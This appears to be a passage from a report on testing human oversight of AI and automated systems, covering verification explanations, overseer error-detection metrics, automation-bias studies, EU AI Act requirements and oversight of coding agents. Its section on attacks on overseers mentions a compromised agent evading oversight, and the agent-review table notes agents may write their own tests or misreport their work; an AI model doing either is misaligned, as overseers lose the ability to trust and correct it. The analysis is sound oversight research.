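To find causes automatically, Coenen and colleagues first narrow the candidates to inputs that either helped force one of the system's steps or appear in the formula and contributed to the violation. Their program then tries sets of candidates, starting with the smallest. It reverses every input in the set and checks whether the runs still break the rule. If they do, it looks for outputs that it can hold at their original values. The search takes exponential time in the worst case, and the program handles only rules about all runs, not rules that require some suitable run to exist.

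For six counterexamples, the program took between 0.06 and 1.5 seconds on a laptop to find every minimal cause. The team also compared its results with those of HyperVis, a visualisation tool that Horak, Coenen and colleagues (2021) presented in *Visual Analysis of Hyperproperties for Understanding Model Checking Results*. For the pair of runs above, HyperVis highlighted the two public outputs that differ at step 2. It missed the secret input because it analysed only events that appear in the formula, and this formula does not mention secrets. The new program found the secret input, and in the other examples it also found causes that HyperVis missed.

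The evaluation shows that the program finds causes the earlier tool missed, but it does not show that seeing these causes helps people understand violations better. One of the six counterexamples had 24 minimal causes. All 24 are correct by the definition, but someone still has to choose which to show an overseer.

### Following both runs on a screen

Analysts have to be able to read the counterexample before they can look for causes. Horak and colleagues give the example of an arbiter, a circuit that decides which of two processes may use a shared resource. They checked whether it treated both processes alike and found that process 0 always went first when both requested the resource at once. The model checker reported this in 140 lines, each giving the value of one variable in one run at one step. Analysts may have to copy such output into a table by hand before they can see a pattern.

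HyperVis does this for them and links five views of the result:

- the formula, with bars that mark its parts
- a graph of the system's states
- a table of every variable in both runs
- a compact timeline
- short statements about which parts of the formula mattered and when

Pointing at an item in one view highlights the matching items in the others, and users can step through both runs as in a debugger. Filtering helps most with large systems. For an implementation of I2C, a widely used protocol for communication between components, filtering reduced the table from 680 columns to the one output that differed between the runs.

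Six people who knew model checking well tried HyperVis in sessions of about an hour. After a demonstration, they worked through three counterexamples while thinking aloud. Two involved a simple drone, one with a mistake in the system and the other with a mistake in the formula. The third had 29 steps and 50 variables. All six found the problem each time, but they relied on different views, and one preferred to work without the written statements that most of the others praised. A common complaint was that the graph was unavailable for the largest example, where a picture of the system would presumably have helped most.

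Nobody in these sessions worked with the raw output for comparison, so we can't tell how much time HyperVis saved or how many errors it prevented. Participants thought it would help novices too, but no novices took part. Horak and colleagues spent a long time designing the tool with specialists in model checking, and an overseer who has never seen a temporal-logic formula would probably need something simpler.

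### Which rules matter at this moment?

An overseer may also want to understand a run in which nothing went wrong. Why did the vehicle just change lanes? Brindise and Langbort (2023), in *Pointwise-in-Time Explanation for Linear Temporal Logic Rules*, describe a method that takes a finished run and a list of rules and gives each rule a status at each moment:

- A rule is active while it applies and the rest of the run still matters to it.
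- It is satisfied at the last moment at which it is active.
- It is inactive if the agent has already fulfilled it or nothing has triggered it.
- It is violated if the run breaks it.

The method also gives a status to each part of a rule, which is often more informative than the status of the whole rule. In one example, an agent walks around a muddy yard under the rule "always, if muddy, do not go inside until wiping off". The whole rule is active at every step because it begins with "always". The part about staying outside is active only from step 2, when the agent gets muddy, to step 5, when it wipes itself off.

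In a second example, an imaginary vehicle makes three trips. On each trip it moves into the left lane and slows down at the same moment, and the overseer has 21 rules that might explain this. The relevant rules show that on the first trip the vehicle was low on fuel and about to turn left, on the second it had entered a construction zone and had to merge, and on the third another vehicle had left it too little room. A few relevant rules are far easier to understand than the raw record, where a single step can have a dozen labels.

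These statuses show which rules applied and whether the vehicle complied, but not whether it acted because of those rules. It might have changed lanes for a reason that no rule on the list covers. Testing for a cause in Halpern and Pearl's sense would require running the vehicle again without the construction zone, but this method relies only on observations of what the vehicle did.

Some labels could also mislead. If the rule is "battery always above 10%" and the battery runs out at the end of the trip, the rule counts as violated from the start, so the overseer has to examine the rule's parts to find out when the problem began. "Inactive" covers both a finished duty and one that never arose, and an overseer might well need to know which. Brindise and Langbort call wider application a critical next step towards showing that the method works in practice.

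### What happened when engineers tried explained counterexamples

Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2023), in *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation*, went further and gave explained counterexamples to engineers at Bosch, the German engineering company. Their method checks how engineers divide a system into components. Each component gets its own requirements, and together these must guarantee what the whole system promises. The method has six steps:

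1. An engineer translates the components and their requirements into a formal notation by hand.
2. A program turns them into a model and a specification in temporal logic.
3. A model checker looks for inconsistencies.
4. If it finds one, another program extracts the conflicting requirements, the components they belong to, and the states and variables where the error appears.
5. That program describes the conflict in restricted English, highlights the error in the counterexample and adds the value that the engineer should have seen there.
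6. The engineer corrects the design and repeats the check.

The team first surveyed 41 engineers with at least some knowledge of formal methods. Thirty found it at least slightly hard to identify inconsistent specifications, and just as many found it hard to understand what the inconsistency was. The second group included 7 of the 11 self-rated experts. One expert said that, even with a counterexample, it is difficult to find a timing problem that appears only after several cycles.

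Thirteen engineers then took part in a before-and-after test. They first received a model checker's raw output for a simple airbag system. After watching a video about the explanation method, they received an explained counterexample for a more complicated Bosch product, an electronic power steering system. The explanation included the two conflicting requirements and showed that one of the system's two control channels was "Passive" in a state where it should have been "Master".

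| Engineers (out of 13) who... | Raw output, airbag | Explanation, power steering |
|---|---|---|
| said they understood the result | 6 | 12 |
| found all the inconsistent components | 8 | 10 |
| found all the inconsistent requirements | 4 | 9 |
| found at least some of those requirements | 5 | 13 |
| also gave the correct reason | 4 | 11 |
| also proposed a correct repair | 4 | 9 |

The explanation seems to help mostly by making the problem easier to locate. Only five engineers found any of the inconsistent requirements in the raw output, but four of those five could explain and repair the fault. With the explanation, 11 of 13 gave the correct reason and 9 a correct repair, proportions no better than with the raw output. The numbers are tiny, but the pattern makes sense because the explanation lists the conflicting requirements in English. Finding them mostly takes reading, while repairing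 them still takes an understanding of the system. Two engineers made a similar point in their comments. The researchers had also highlighted the requirements in the raw output, which a model checker would not normally do, but the engineers had to read those as temporal-logic formulas.

It is harder to judge how much of the improvement is due to the explanation. Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2021) acknowledged in *A User-Study Protocol for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* that a test without a control group falls short of a true experiment. They left out the control group because they did not expect to find 30 to 40 people at Bosch who knew formal methods. Everyone saw the raw output first, so practice may have raised the later scores. The power steering system was harder, which probably lowered them. Nobody can separate these influences from the explanation's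 effect. The team could have balanced them with the same 13 people by having half start with the explanation and by swapping the two systems between the groups.

The engineers' opinions are weaker evidence than their task scores. All 13 agreed that the explanation helped them understand inconsistencies better and saved them time, but the study reports no measured times. They had also just watched a video about the method and knew that colleagues had developed it, although answering anonymously should have made it easier to be critical. When asked whether they would use the method in their own projects, only four were positive. Five were doubtful and four had no opinion, mostly because the method did not fit their existing tools and processes. These answers may be the most believable in the study, since the researchers were presumably hoping for more support.

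The study shows that most of these engineers could diagnose a fault in a real product from an explained counterexample, but its conclusion that the results "prove" better and quicker understanding is too strong.

### What "verified" leaves out

When a model satisfies its specification, the model checker has no violation to display. It typically reports "true", which someone then turns into "verified" on a slide, a certificate or a screen. One verification expert at Bosch said the key question about an inconsistency was whether the model or the specification was wrong. A failed check prompts people to ask this, but they may not think to ask it after a successful one.

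An error in the model may hide a danger, as when the model of the radiation therapy machine had the spreader move instantly. Several of the Bosch engineers said that models in industry are often incomplete, and a check can succeed because the dangerous part is missing from the model.

A property can also hold vacuously, which means that it holds only because the situation it is about never occurs. Suppose an engineer checks the rule

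$$\Box(\mathit{detected}\rightarrow\neg\mathit{passing})$$

It means that whenever the car has detected a signalling bus, the car is not passing it. As Brindise and Langbort point out, a rule of the form "if *x*, then *y*" is trivially satisfied when *x* does not occur. If an error in the model prevents the car from ever detecting a bus, the rule holds in every run, even those where the car passes signalling buses.

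Engineers can catch this particular mistake by asking the model checker to prove something they hope is false, namely that the car never detects a bus:

$$\Box\,\neg\,\mathit{detected}$$

If this holds, the earlier success was vacuous. If it fails, the counterexample is a run in which the car detects a bus and, since the original rule holds, is not passing it at that moment. An overseer can look at this run to see what the rule does. However, Horak and colleagues note that such a witness for a proved property is only one of many and may not represent the property well. For example, the model checker might return a run in which the car detects the bus while parked.

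Finally, a proof may depend on an assumption that nobody tells the overseer about. The engineers who repaired the school-bus design would know that the proof depends on perfect sensors, but a remote agent who saw only "verified" might trust the car most in fog, when that assumption is least likely to hold.

Researchers know little about how people interpret the word "verified". Carreira, Mendes and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Usable Security to Improve the Impact of Formal Verification*, wrote that no study had yet examined how formal verification affects people's use of software. They warned developers not to overstate its guarantees, because a verified product may still be vulnerable. In a study by Mai and colleagues, many cryptocurrency users made a comparable mistake, assuming that nobody could track their transactions because the system used encryption.

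Two of the same researchers, Carreira and Mendes (2025), later ran a preliminary study with 15 people and a main study with 200. In *Are Users More Willing to Use Formally Verified Password Managers?*, they conclude that users see formal verification as desirable. That is good news for companies that want people to adopt verified software, but it does not show that users know what the proof covers. Someone who wrongly believes that verified software cannot fail would presumably also find verification desirable. Carreira and Mendes write that formal verification can prove the absence of errors with the certainty of a mathematical theorem. That certainty applies only to errors that the specification rules out, and only as far as the model matches the real software.

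A more precise label could prevent some of these misunderstandings. "Will not pass a signalling bus that its cameras have detected" is clumsier than "verified", but it would give the agent in Michigan a reason to watch for buses that the cameras have missed.

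## How is an oversight arrangement tested?

Even with a precise label, the agent in Michigan may not spot a school bus in time. The outcome also depends on the agent's screen, training and workload, and on what the car does with the answer, so someone has to test all of these together.

### The parts of an arrangement

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for deciding what such a test should cover. It separates the task layer, where an AI system does its work, from the oversight layer, where people monitor that work and intervene. In the paper's medical example, the task layer includes an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head scans and a radiologist who uses its results to make a diagnosis. The oversight layer includes a senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses and a safety officer who watches for declining accuracy. The layers consist of roles,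 so a radiologist who uses the tool and also reports its errors belongs to both.

The oversight layer often needs three parts:

- Real-time oversight deals with single outputs, for example when a radiologist corrects the report on one patient.
- Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases and changes the system, for example by retraining it.
- Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts, for example when a hospital's compliance officer orders retraining after reports from patients.

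Testing only the real-time part of an oversight arrangement can miss a lot. Someone who checks job applications one at a time is unlikely to notice that a system rejects slightly too many women, but a reviewer with a month of results might see it immediately.

Gaube and colleagues call oversight effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe, and they distinguish three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, the person identifies inadequate behaviour and decides whether to override it. In synergy, the person corrects bad outputs and leaves good ones alone, to the point where the person and machine together do better than either would alone.

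Under the framework, an overseer may miss something because the information was not available, because they did not notice it, or because they misinterpreted it. The Asiana crew, for instance, had the word HOLD in front of them but did not notice it.

Even a handover is harder to test than it looks, because the system may not detect that it needs help. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the data protection authority for EU institutions, includes automatic handover in a list of flawed assumptions. One of its examples is a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky.

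Experiments often begin with an alarm, so participants don't have to notice the danger themselves. In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 participants monitored a simulated drone. In the demonstration task, the drone got into a critical situation after 30 seconds, and a sound and highlighted icons alerted participants. Ten seconds later, they saw six possible actions, some of which an AI aid could grey out. This design suits a study of how responsible people feel for the outcome, but it could not show whether participants would have noticed the danger without the alarm.

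### Freezing the simulation

The best-known test of situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which the engineer Mica Endsley introduced in the late 1980s. While operators work in a simulator, the experimenter freezes the simulation at moments they cannot predict, blanks the screens and asks them about the situation, then compares their answers with the simulator's record. The experimenter might ask a remote agent one question for each part of situation awareness: whether the vehicle ahead has flashing lights, why the car has stopped, and what the car will do if the agent answers "No".

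Freezing the task and questioning operators while their screens are blank is more informative than asking them to rate their own awareness, because people can't report what they don't know they have missed. But it needs a simulator, since nobody can freeze real traffic. The interruption may disturb the work, and the questions can teach operators what to watch for later in the session. Blank screens also make it partly a test of memory. An operator who remembers few details and looks them up when necessary will score badly, even if this works well on the job. One alternative leaves the screens on and measures how quickly the operator answers, but then the questions take attention away from the work.

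The experimenter also has to decide in advance which facts matter. Asking a Boeing 777 crew "Will the autothrottle keep your speed?" could have revealed a false belief before it contributed to a crash. But an experimenter who shared that belief would not have thought to ask, or would have marked the wrong answer as correct.

### Counting hits and false alarms

An overseer with good situation awareness may still miss errors. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose measuring error detection directly with signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception. The theory separates sensitivity, or how well someone can tell faulty outputs from sound ones, from response bias, or how readily they report an error given the same evidence.

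The theory assumes that every output strikes the overseer as more or less suspicious. Faulty outputs look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, so the overseer has to choose a threshold and flag whatever lies above it. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, sensitivity is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations:

$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

The hit rate *H* is the share of faulty outputs that the overseer flags, and the false alarm rate *F* is the share of sound outputs it flags. The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.8) is about 0.84.

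Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are faulty. The overseer catches 40 of them and wrongly flags 95 of the other 950. Then *H* is 0.8, *F* is 0.1, and

$$d'=0.84-(-1.28)\approx 2.1$$

Someone who flagged outputs at random would score 0, so this overseer is fairly good. But only 40 of the 135 flags (30%) are correct, because sound outputs outnumber faulty ones by 19 to 1. If faults become rarer, the percentage of correct flags falls further, even though the overseer's sensitivity is unchanged. The overseer could raise the threshold so that only 1% of sound outputs get flagged, but with the same sensitivity, the hit rate would drop to 42%.

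| Outputs | Faulty | Threshold | Faults caught | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | original | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 10,000 | 50 | original | 40 | 995 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 50 | raised | 21 | 10 | 68% |
| 10,000 | 50 | raised | 21 | 100 | 17% |

People seem more reluctant to flag things that are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports experiments in which people labelled items and missed a larger share of the targets when targets were less common. In one experiment, where 10% of the items were targets, people missed more than half of the targets. Combining several people's judgements reduced misses in almost every other condition, but not in this one. If three people each have a 60% chance of missing a target and judge independently, the majority will miss it 65% of the time. The participants were labelling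 data, not overseeing an AI system, but a panel of overseers that decides by majority could have the same problem.

Realistic tests take a long time when faults are rare. If one output in 200 is faulty, an overseer has to check about 10,000 outputs to encounter 50 faults. Testers can save time by planting extra faults, but overseers who meet more faults than usual will probably catch a larger share of them, so the test will overstate how well they do in normal work. Even 50 faults give only a rough estimate of an overseer's hit rate. An overseer who catches 40 of them could plausibly have a true hit rate between 67% and 89%.

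### When a good detector does harm

An overseer can pass a test of error detection and still fail the test for synergy. Suppose the 1,000 outputs are yes-or-no decisions, 50 of which the AI gets wrong, and the overseer reverses every one that looks faulty. With the original threshold, the overseer misses 10 errors and reverses 95 correct decisions, for a total of 105 errors, more than the AI makes alone. With the raised threshold, the overseer catches about half as many of the AI's errors, but the total falls to 39, which is fewer than the AI makes alone.

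This changes if missed faults are worse than false alarms. If a missed fault does ten times as much harm as a wrongly reversed decision, the total harm is 500 units for the AI alone, 195 with the original threshold and 300 with the raised one. So the testers have to decide how harmful each kind of error is before they can say which overseer did better. The organisation could send flagged cases for a second check instead of reversing them, which would limit the harm from false alarms but take more time.

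In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes growing evidence that teams of people and AI often do worse than the AI alone.

Reliance is also easy to measure badly. A person who follows an AI system's advice 80% of the time may have agreed with it from the start. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) therefore considers only cases where the person's first decision differed from the recommendation, and measures how often people accept correct and incorrect advice. If they accept correct advice much more often, they can tell good advice from bad.

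### Why unfairness is harder to score

To count hits, a tester needs to know which outputs are faulty. A later scan may settle whether a patient had a haemorrhage, but there is no equivalent test of whether a rejected job applicant was treated fairly. Langer and colleagues point out that the tester must first choose a standard of fairness, and the score depends on that choice.

Suppose the overseer from the earlier example is checking applications, and 50 decisions are unfair by one standard. The overseer flags 40 of those and 95 others, for a sensitivity of 2.1. By a second standard, a different set of 50 decisions is unfair, and the overseer flagged only 10 of them. Sensitivity is then 0.3 for the same 135 flags, and both standards may be reasonable.

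Testers could avoid this problem by telling overseers which standard to use. But the test would then measure only whether people can apply that standard, which may miss other kinds of unfairness. Biewer and colleagues' fairness monitor has the same limitation, since it checks for only one kind of violation.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

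| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The inexperienced group showed little sign of telling correct suggestions from wrong ones. They departed from correct suggestions about 20% of the time and replaced wrong suggestions with the correct rating equally often. They may also have replaced some wrong suggestions with a different wrong rating, so the second figure slightly understates their ability to notice errors. These figures do not predict performance in a hospital, because a system that is wrong in 30% of cases would probably not stay in use, and rarer errors might be even harder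 to catch.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, also found that training protects against automation bias. The odds ratio for the higher level of training was 0.09, a very large effect, but the sample was small and the residents judged written case descriptions instead of images.

The European Commission's researchers tested whether professionals would stop an AI system from discriminating. In the experiment, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions. Some got advice from an AI system that discriminated, others from one designed to be fair. Participants followed the advice about 55% of the time, whichever system it came from. Gender bias was lower with the fair system but did not disappear. EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight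 alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

An overall acceptance rate cannot show how well participants judged individual recommendations. But if they had been good at catching discriminatory advice, they should have followed the discriminatory system less often. Poor detection could explain why they did not. Interviews suggested another reason, that participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A better display would not have changed that, because they lacked fitting intentions.

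Evidence on remedies is mixed. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that warnings reduced how much people adopted an AI system's bias in a simulated medical task. Its participants were not medical experts, and it made no difference whether the system's errors were false positives or false negatives. Warnings might also make people distrust good advice, so a test should count how much of it they reject. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece by researchers in the field, describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice. It also mentions successes, such as child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's bad advice.

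### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the organisation that uses it.

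*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) says that, under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, overseers should understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its outputs correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or override its outputs, and to stop the system with a button or something similar.

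The article sets no minimum hit rate or maximum handover time. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) criticised the original proposal for demanding effective oversight with little guidance on how to achieve it. The European Parliament wanted to add that people should not intervene if doing so would increase the risk or harm performance. That would have made synergy legally relevant, but the adopted text has no such exception.

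These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that harmonised standards translate legal requirements into technical specifications and help providers show that they comply. The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. DIN, the German standards body, published the draft in August 2026 and accepted comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

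The draft divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It also has clauses on how much time overseers have to react and on systems where real-time intervention is technically impossible. The most relevant clause for testers is "Testing for automation bias". According to DIN's table of contents, it takes up less than a page, so it is unlikely to specify an experiment in much detail.

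To speed up work on AI standards, the European standards bodies may skip the usual formal vote if the enquiry has a positive outcome. In that case, they will deal with comments on the draft in the next version rather than the first edition, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A related standard, on quality management, has already been published, according to a list from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site.

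There is also an international document, ISO/IEC 42105. According to DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), it reached the draft international standard stage, and the German enquiry closed on 16 February 2026. Its title describes it as guidance, so following it does not necessarily show that an organisation meets Article 14.

### Checklists and experiments

Langer and colleagues expect compliance tests to fall somewhere between two extremes. At one extreme, an auditor would turn Article 14 into a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has been made aware of automation bias, whether they have had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. At the other, overseers would monitor the system for a set period while researchers recorded whether they caught errors, intervened when necessary and overrode bad decisions correctly.

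Checklists take little effort and can reveal basic defects. Gaube and colleagues developed a template for describing an oversight arrangement and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it showed that two people shared responsibility in a way that might let each leave the work to the other, a defect that an experiment with a single overseer would not have found.

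But oversight can fail even when the checklist is complete. The radiology experiment gives no reason to think that a briefing on automation bias would have been enough to restore the radiologists' accuracy. A stop button on the checklist could be what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option", and the only way to find out is to press it.

Experiments provide much better evidence, but few organisations could run one properly. *Don't blame me* needed 271 participants, by its own calculation, to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, and a hospital with four senior radiologists cannot run a test of that size. A result from one hospital may not apply to another, and Langer and colleagues note that it is unclear whether organisations should repeat the test after every software update or change of staff. They suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment where the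 checklist's answers are not clear enough.

This is sensible, but the seriousness of the possible harm should also matter. If a system could kill someone, clear answers about its stop button are weak evidence that oversight will work. Providers could share some of the cost of testing by trying a display with overseers from many customers, leaving each customer to check workload, staffing and authority locally. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, organisations could justify almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible one.

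### Does oversight legitimise flawed systems?

Ben Green thinks oversight requirements can do more harm than good. Green's 2022 article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask of them, so the policies provide little protection. They also make it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems, because a person appears to be in control. When something goes wrong, that person can take the blame instead of the agency or the developer.

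*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts a 2019 experiment by Green and Yiling Chen in which people who saw an algorithm's risk score did not make more accurate decisions, and in some conditions the racial disparity in their decisions grew. Laux cites research in which people initially trusted an AI system more when they were told that a human was involved. That trust is misplaced if the oversight doesn't work.

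In 2020, an algorithm used to set exam grades in Britain gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The exam regulator, Ofqual, had an external advisory group, but EDPS reports that the group had no power to change the algorithm.

Laux accepts that overseers are fallible, though he notes that researchers still disagree about how strong the evidence of bias is. He proposes building distrust of overseers into institutions, as democracies do with officials. The safeguards include requirements that overseers would have to justify their decisions, serve for limited periods and decide collectively. Laux also distinguishes first-degree overseers, who can influence a decision before it is made, from second-degree overseers, who review and correct it afterwards. A second-degree overseer could catch some of the first one's mistakes. But if each overseer usually misses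 a rare fault, a majority vote will miss it even more often.

Walter (2023) draws a stricter conclusion, that organisations should rely on human overseers only where they have proved effective for the case in question. Green also wants evidence before a government adopts an algorithm, which narrows the disagreement. A requirement to test oversight would meet much of Green's objection, since an agency could no longer just point to the presence of a person. Part of the objection would remain, because even a test showing that an overseer catches 80% of a system's errors can't establish that a government should be scoring people for that purpose at all.

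### Attacks on the overseer

Most tests assume that nobody is trying to deceive the overseer. In *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) argue that oversight gives attackers a new target. If a hospital or power grid relies on a person to catch dangerous outputs, an attacker can target that person or the information and controls they depend on.

Ditz and colleagues, several of whom work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, analyse oversight as if it were an IT application. They first draw the flow of data between users, the AI system, the overseer, the overseer's software, management and outside advisers. They then mark the five boundaries where one side has more rights than the other, such as the boundary between the AI system and the overseer who can shut it down. Next, they look for threats with STRIDE, an established security method named after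 six kinds of threat:

- spoofing, or pretending to be someone else
- tampering with data
- repudiation, or denying that one did something
- information disclosure
- denial of service
- elevation of privilege, or gaining rights one should not have

Finally, they look for countermeasures and check that they haven't missed anything important.

An attacker can target each of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions. False data can undermine an overseer's epistemic access, and a blocked connection can remove their causal power. Threats can destroy an overseer's self-control, and an attacker who gets a job as an overseer lacks fitting intentions. A powerful AI agent that has been compromised might also try to evade oversight.

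Some of the countermeasures, such as encryption, intrusion detection and staff training, are familiar from other IT systems. Organisations can also simulate attacks, which is known as red teaming. This would usefully supplement an error-detection test, because an overseer who catches 80% of faults in genuine records may catch none if an attacker has altered them.

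## Do these methods work for AI agents and AI-written code?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that plans and carries out tasks by using other software. Rushby could model part of the MD-88's autopilot with two variables because its designers had written down its modes and what changes them. A language model has no such description, and its behaviour depends on billions of numbers adjusted in training and on the text it has received so far, so a model checker has no compact model to search.

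Agents' actions also vary much more than an autopilot's, because a coding agent may be able to run any command its computer accepts. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that nobody can list every sequence of actions an agent might take, because developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions. Agents produce output faster than people can read it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that traditional tools such as emergency kill switches and rollbacks might not work on agents.

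### What developers check

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. All used agents at work at least weekly, and 13 had programmed for seven years or more. The researchers worked at Microsoft, and so did 12 of the developers, partly because confidentiality agreements made developers at other firms reluctant to take part.

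They did much of their oversight before the agent started work, by setting limits (such as a list of things it must never delete), drafting plans with it and breaking large tasks into small ones. They rarely watched it work, and most looked at its reasoning only when something seemed wrong, such as a run taking unusually long. The researchers suspect that small tasks finished too quickly to be worth watching.

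Afterwards, developers inspected changes to the code, test results and the agent's summaries. Some were very thorough. One approved every single line, because colleagues would rely on knowing exactly how the code worked. Others let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Reviewing was slow because the developers hadn't written the code themselves, and after each correction they felt they had to read everything again in case the agent had changed something else. To cope, they used four shortcuts:

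| Shortcut | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Judge the agent's plan instead of its code | The agent may not follow the plan |
| Treat passing tests as a guarantee of correct code | The tests may miss a case, and the agent may have written them |
| Skim the code, summaries and stated reasons | The agent's account of its work may be wrong |
| Trust the agent in unfamiliar territory | The developer is least able to spot mistakes there |

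One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They reviewed every line but said they weren't qualified to judge Go code. Another developer gave two agents the same prompt and was more confident when the agents agreed, but agreement is weak evidence if both tend to make the same mistakes.

The study recorded what developers said they did and did not measure how many errors they missed. Some of these shortcuts are sensible for a throwaway prototype, but not watching the agent would be riskier on longer tasks.

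### Does overseeing agents erode the skills it requires?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents keep asking for approval until users stop paying attention to what they approve. Users also no longer do the work themselves, so their skills and situation awareness fade, much as Bainbridge described in process plants. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, and tired overseers approve anything fluent, training may reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. This part of the argument is new, because the automatic controllers Bainbridge described did not learn from their operators' lapses.

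They cite studies of skill loss under sustained AI use, developers' complaints about reviewing agents, and brain recordings showing reduced connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They also cite research finding that users prefer and trust models that agree with them too readily, and the developer interview study that Passi co-wrote. Little of this evidence comes from following people who oversee agents over time, and writing an essay with a chatbot is a different job from checking an agent. The training loop is a plausible hypothesis, and they describe it as potential.

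The best argument against them is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. These differences may make adaptation difficult, but they don't show that it will fail. The interviewed developers had already adapted by giving agents smaller tasks and stricter limits. Approving more quickly can also be reasonable if the agent has become more reliable.

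Mitchell and colleagues argue that better tools will solve only part of the problem, because explanations can increase misplaced trust and no interface prevents fatigue during a long session. They propose breaks, regular practice without AI, and having overseers record their own view before they see the agent's.

Researchers have not yet established whether overseeing agents makes people steadily worse at catching errors. One of the paper's proposals, to plant known errors in an agent's output and record whether overseers catch them, would help answer this. Repeating the test over months and also counting false alarms would show whether overseers become less able to tell errors from correct output.

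The paper also recommends letting machines verify whatever doesn't need human judgement. Formal methods can help here even without a model of the agent, by constraining its actions or checking its output.

### A small automaton that constrains an agent

In *CEDAR*, Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi (2026) tried this in the video game Minecraft. They told an agent, for example, to collect diamonds but sleep at night. CEDAR turns each part of an instruction into a finite automaton, a small transition system that accepts some sequences of events and rejects others. One automaton represents the skill of mining diamonds, and another represents the rule about sleeping.

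To learn an automaton, CEDAR uses a relative of L*, the algorithm that also computes minimal user models. A language model answers questions about whether a given sequence fits the instruction. The agent then tries out the resulting skill in the game, and any failure becomes a counterexample that corrects the automaton. Finally, CEDAR combines the skill $A_g$ with the constraint $A_c$:

$$L(A_g\cap A_c)=L(A_g)\cap L(A_c)$$

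Here *L* is the set of sequences that an automaton accepts. The combined controller tracks the current state of both automata and allows only sequences that both accept. The diamond skill has seven states and the sleeping rule has nine, which gives 63 possible pairs, but only 17 are reachable.

The team compared CEDAR with Voyager and CodeAct, two agents that write ordinary programs to act. Each ran with and without an assertion, a line of code that checks whether the agent has slept. Every version had five trials:

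| Agent | Found a diamond | Kept the rule | Reported as doing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Voyager with assertions | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| CodeAct | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| CodeAct with assertions | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| CEDAR | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The second row cannot be right, because if four of five runs found a diamond and two kept the rule, at least one run must have done both. CEDAR still has the best results by a wide margin, but with only five trials, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate extends down to 48%.

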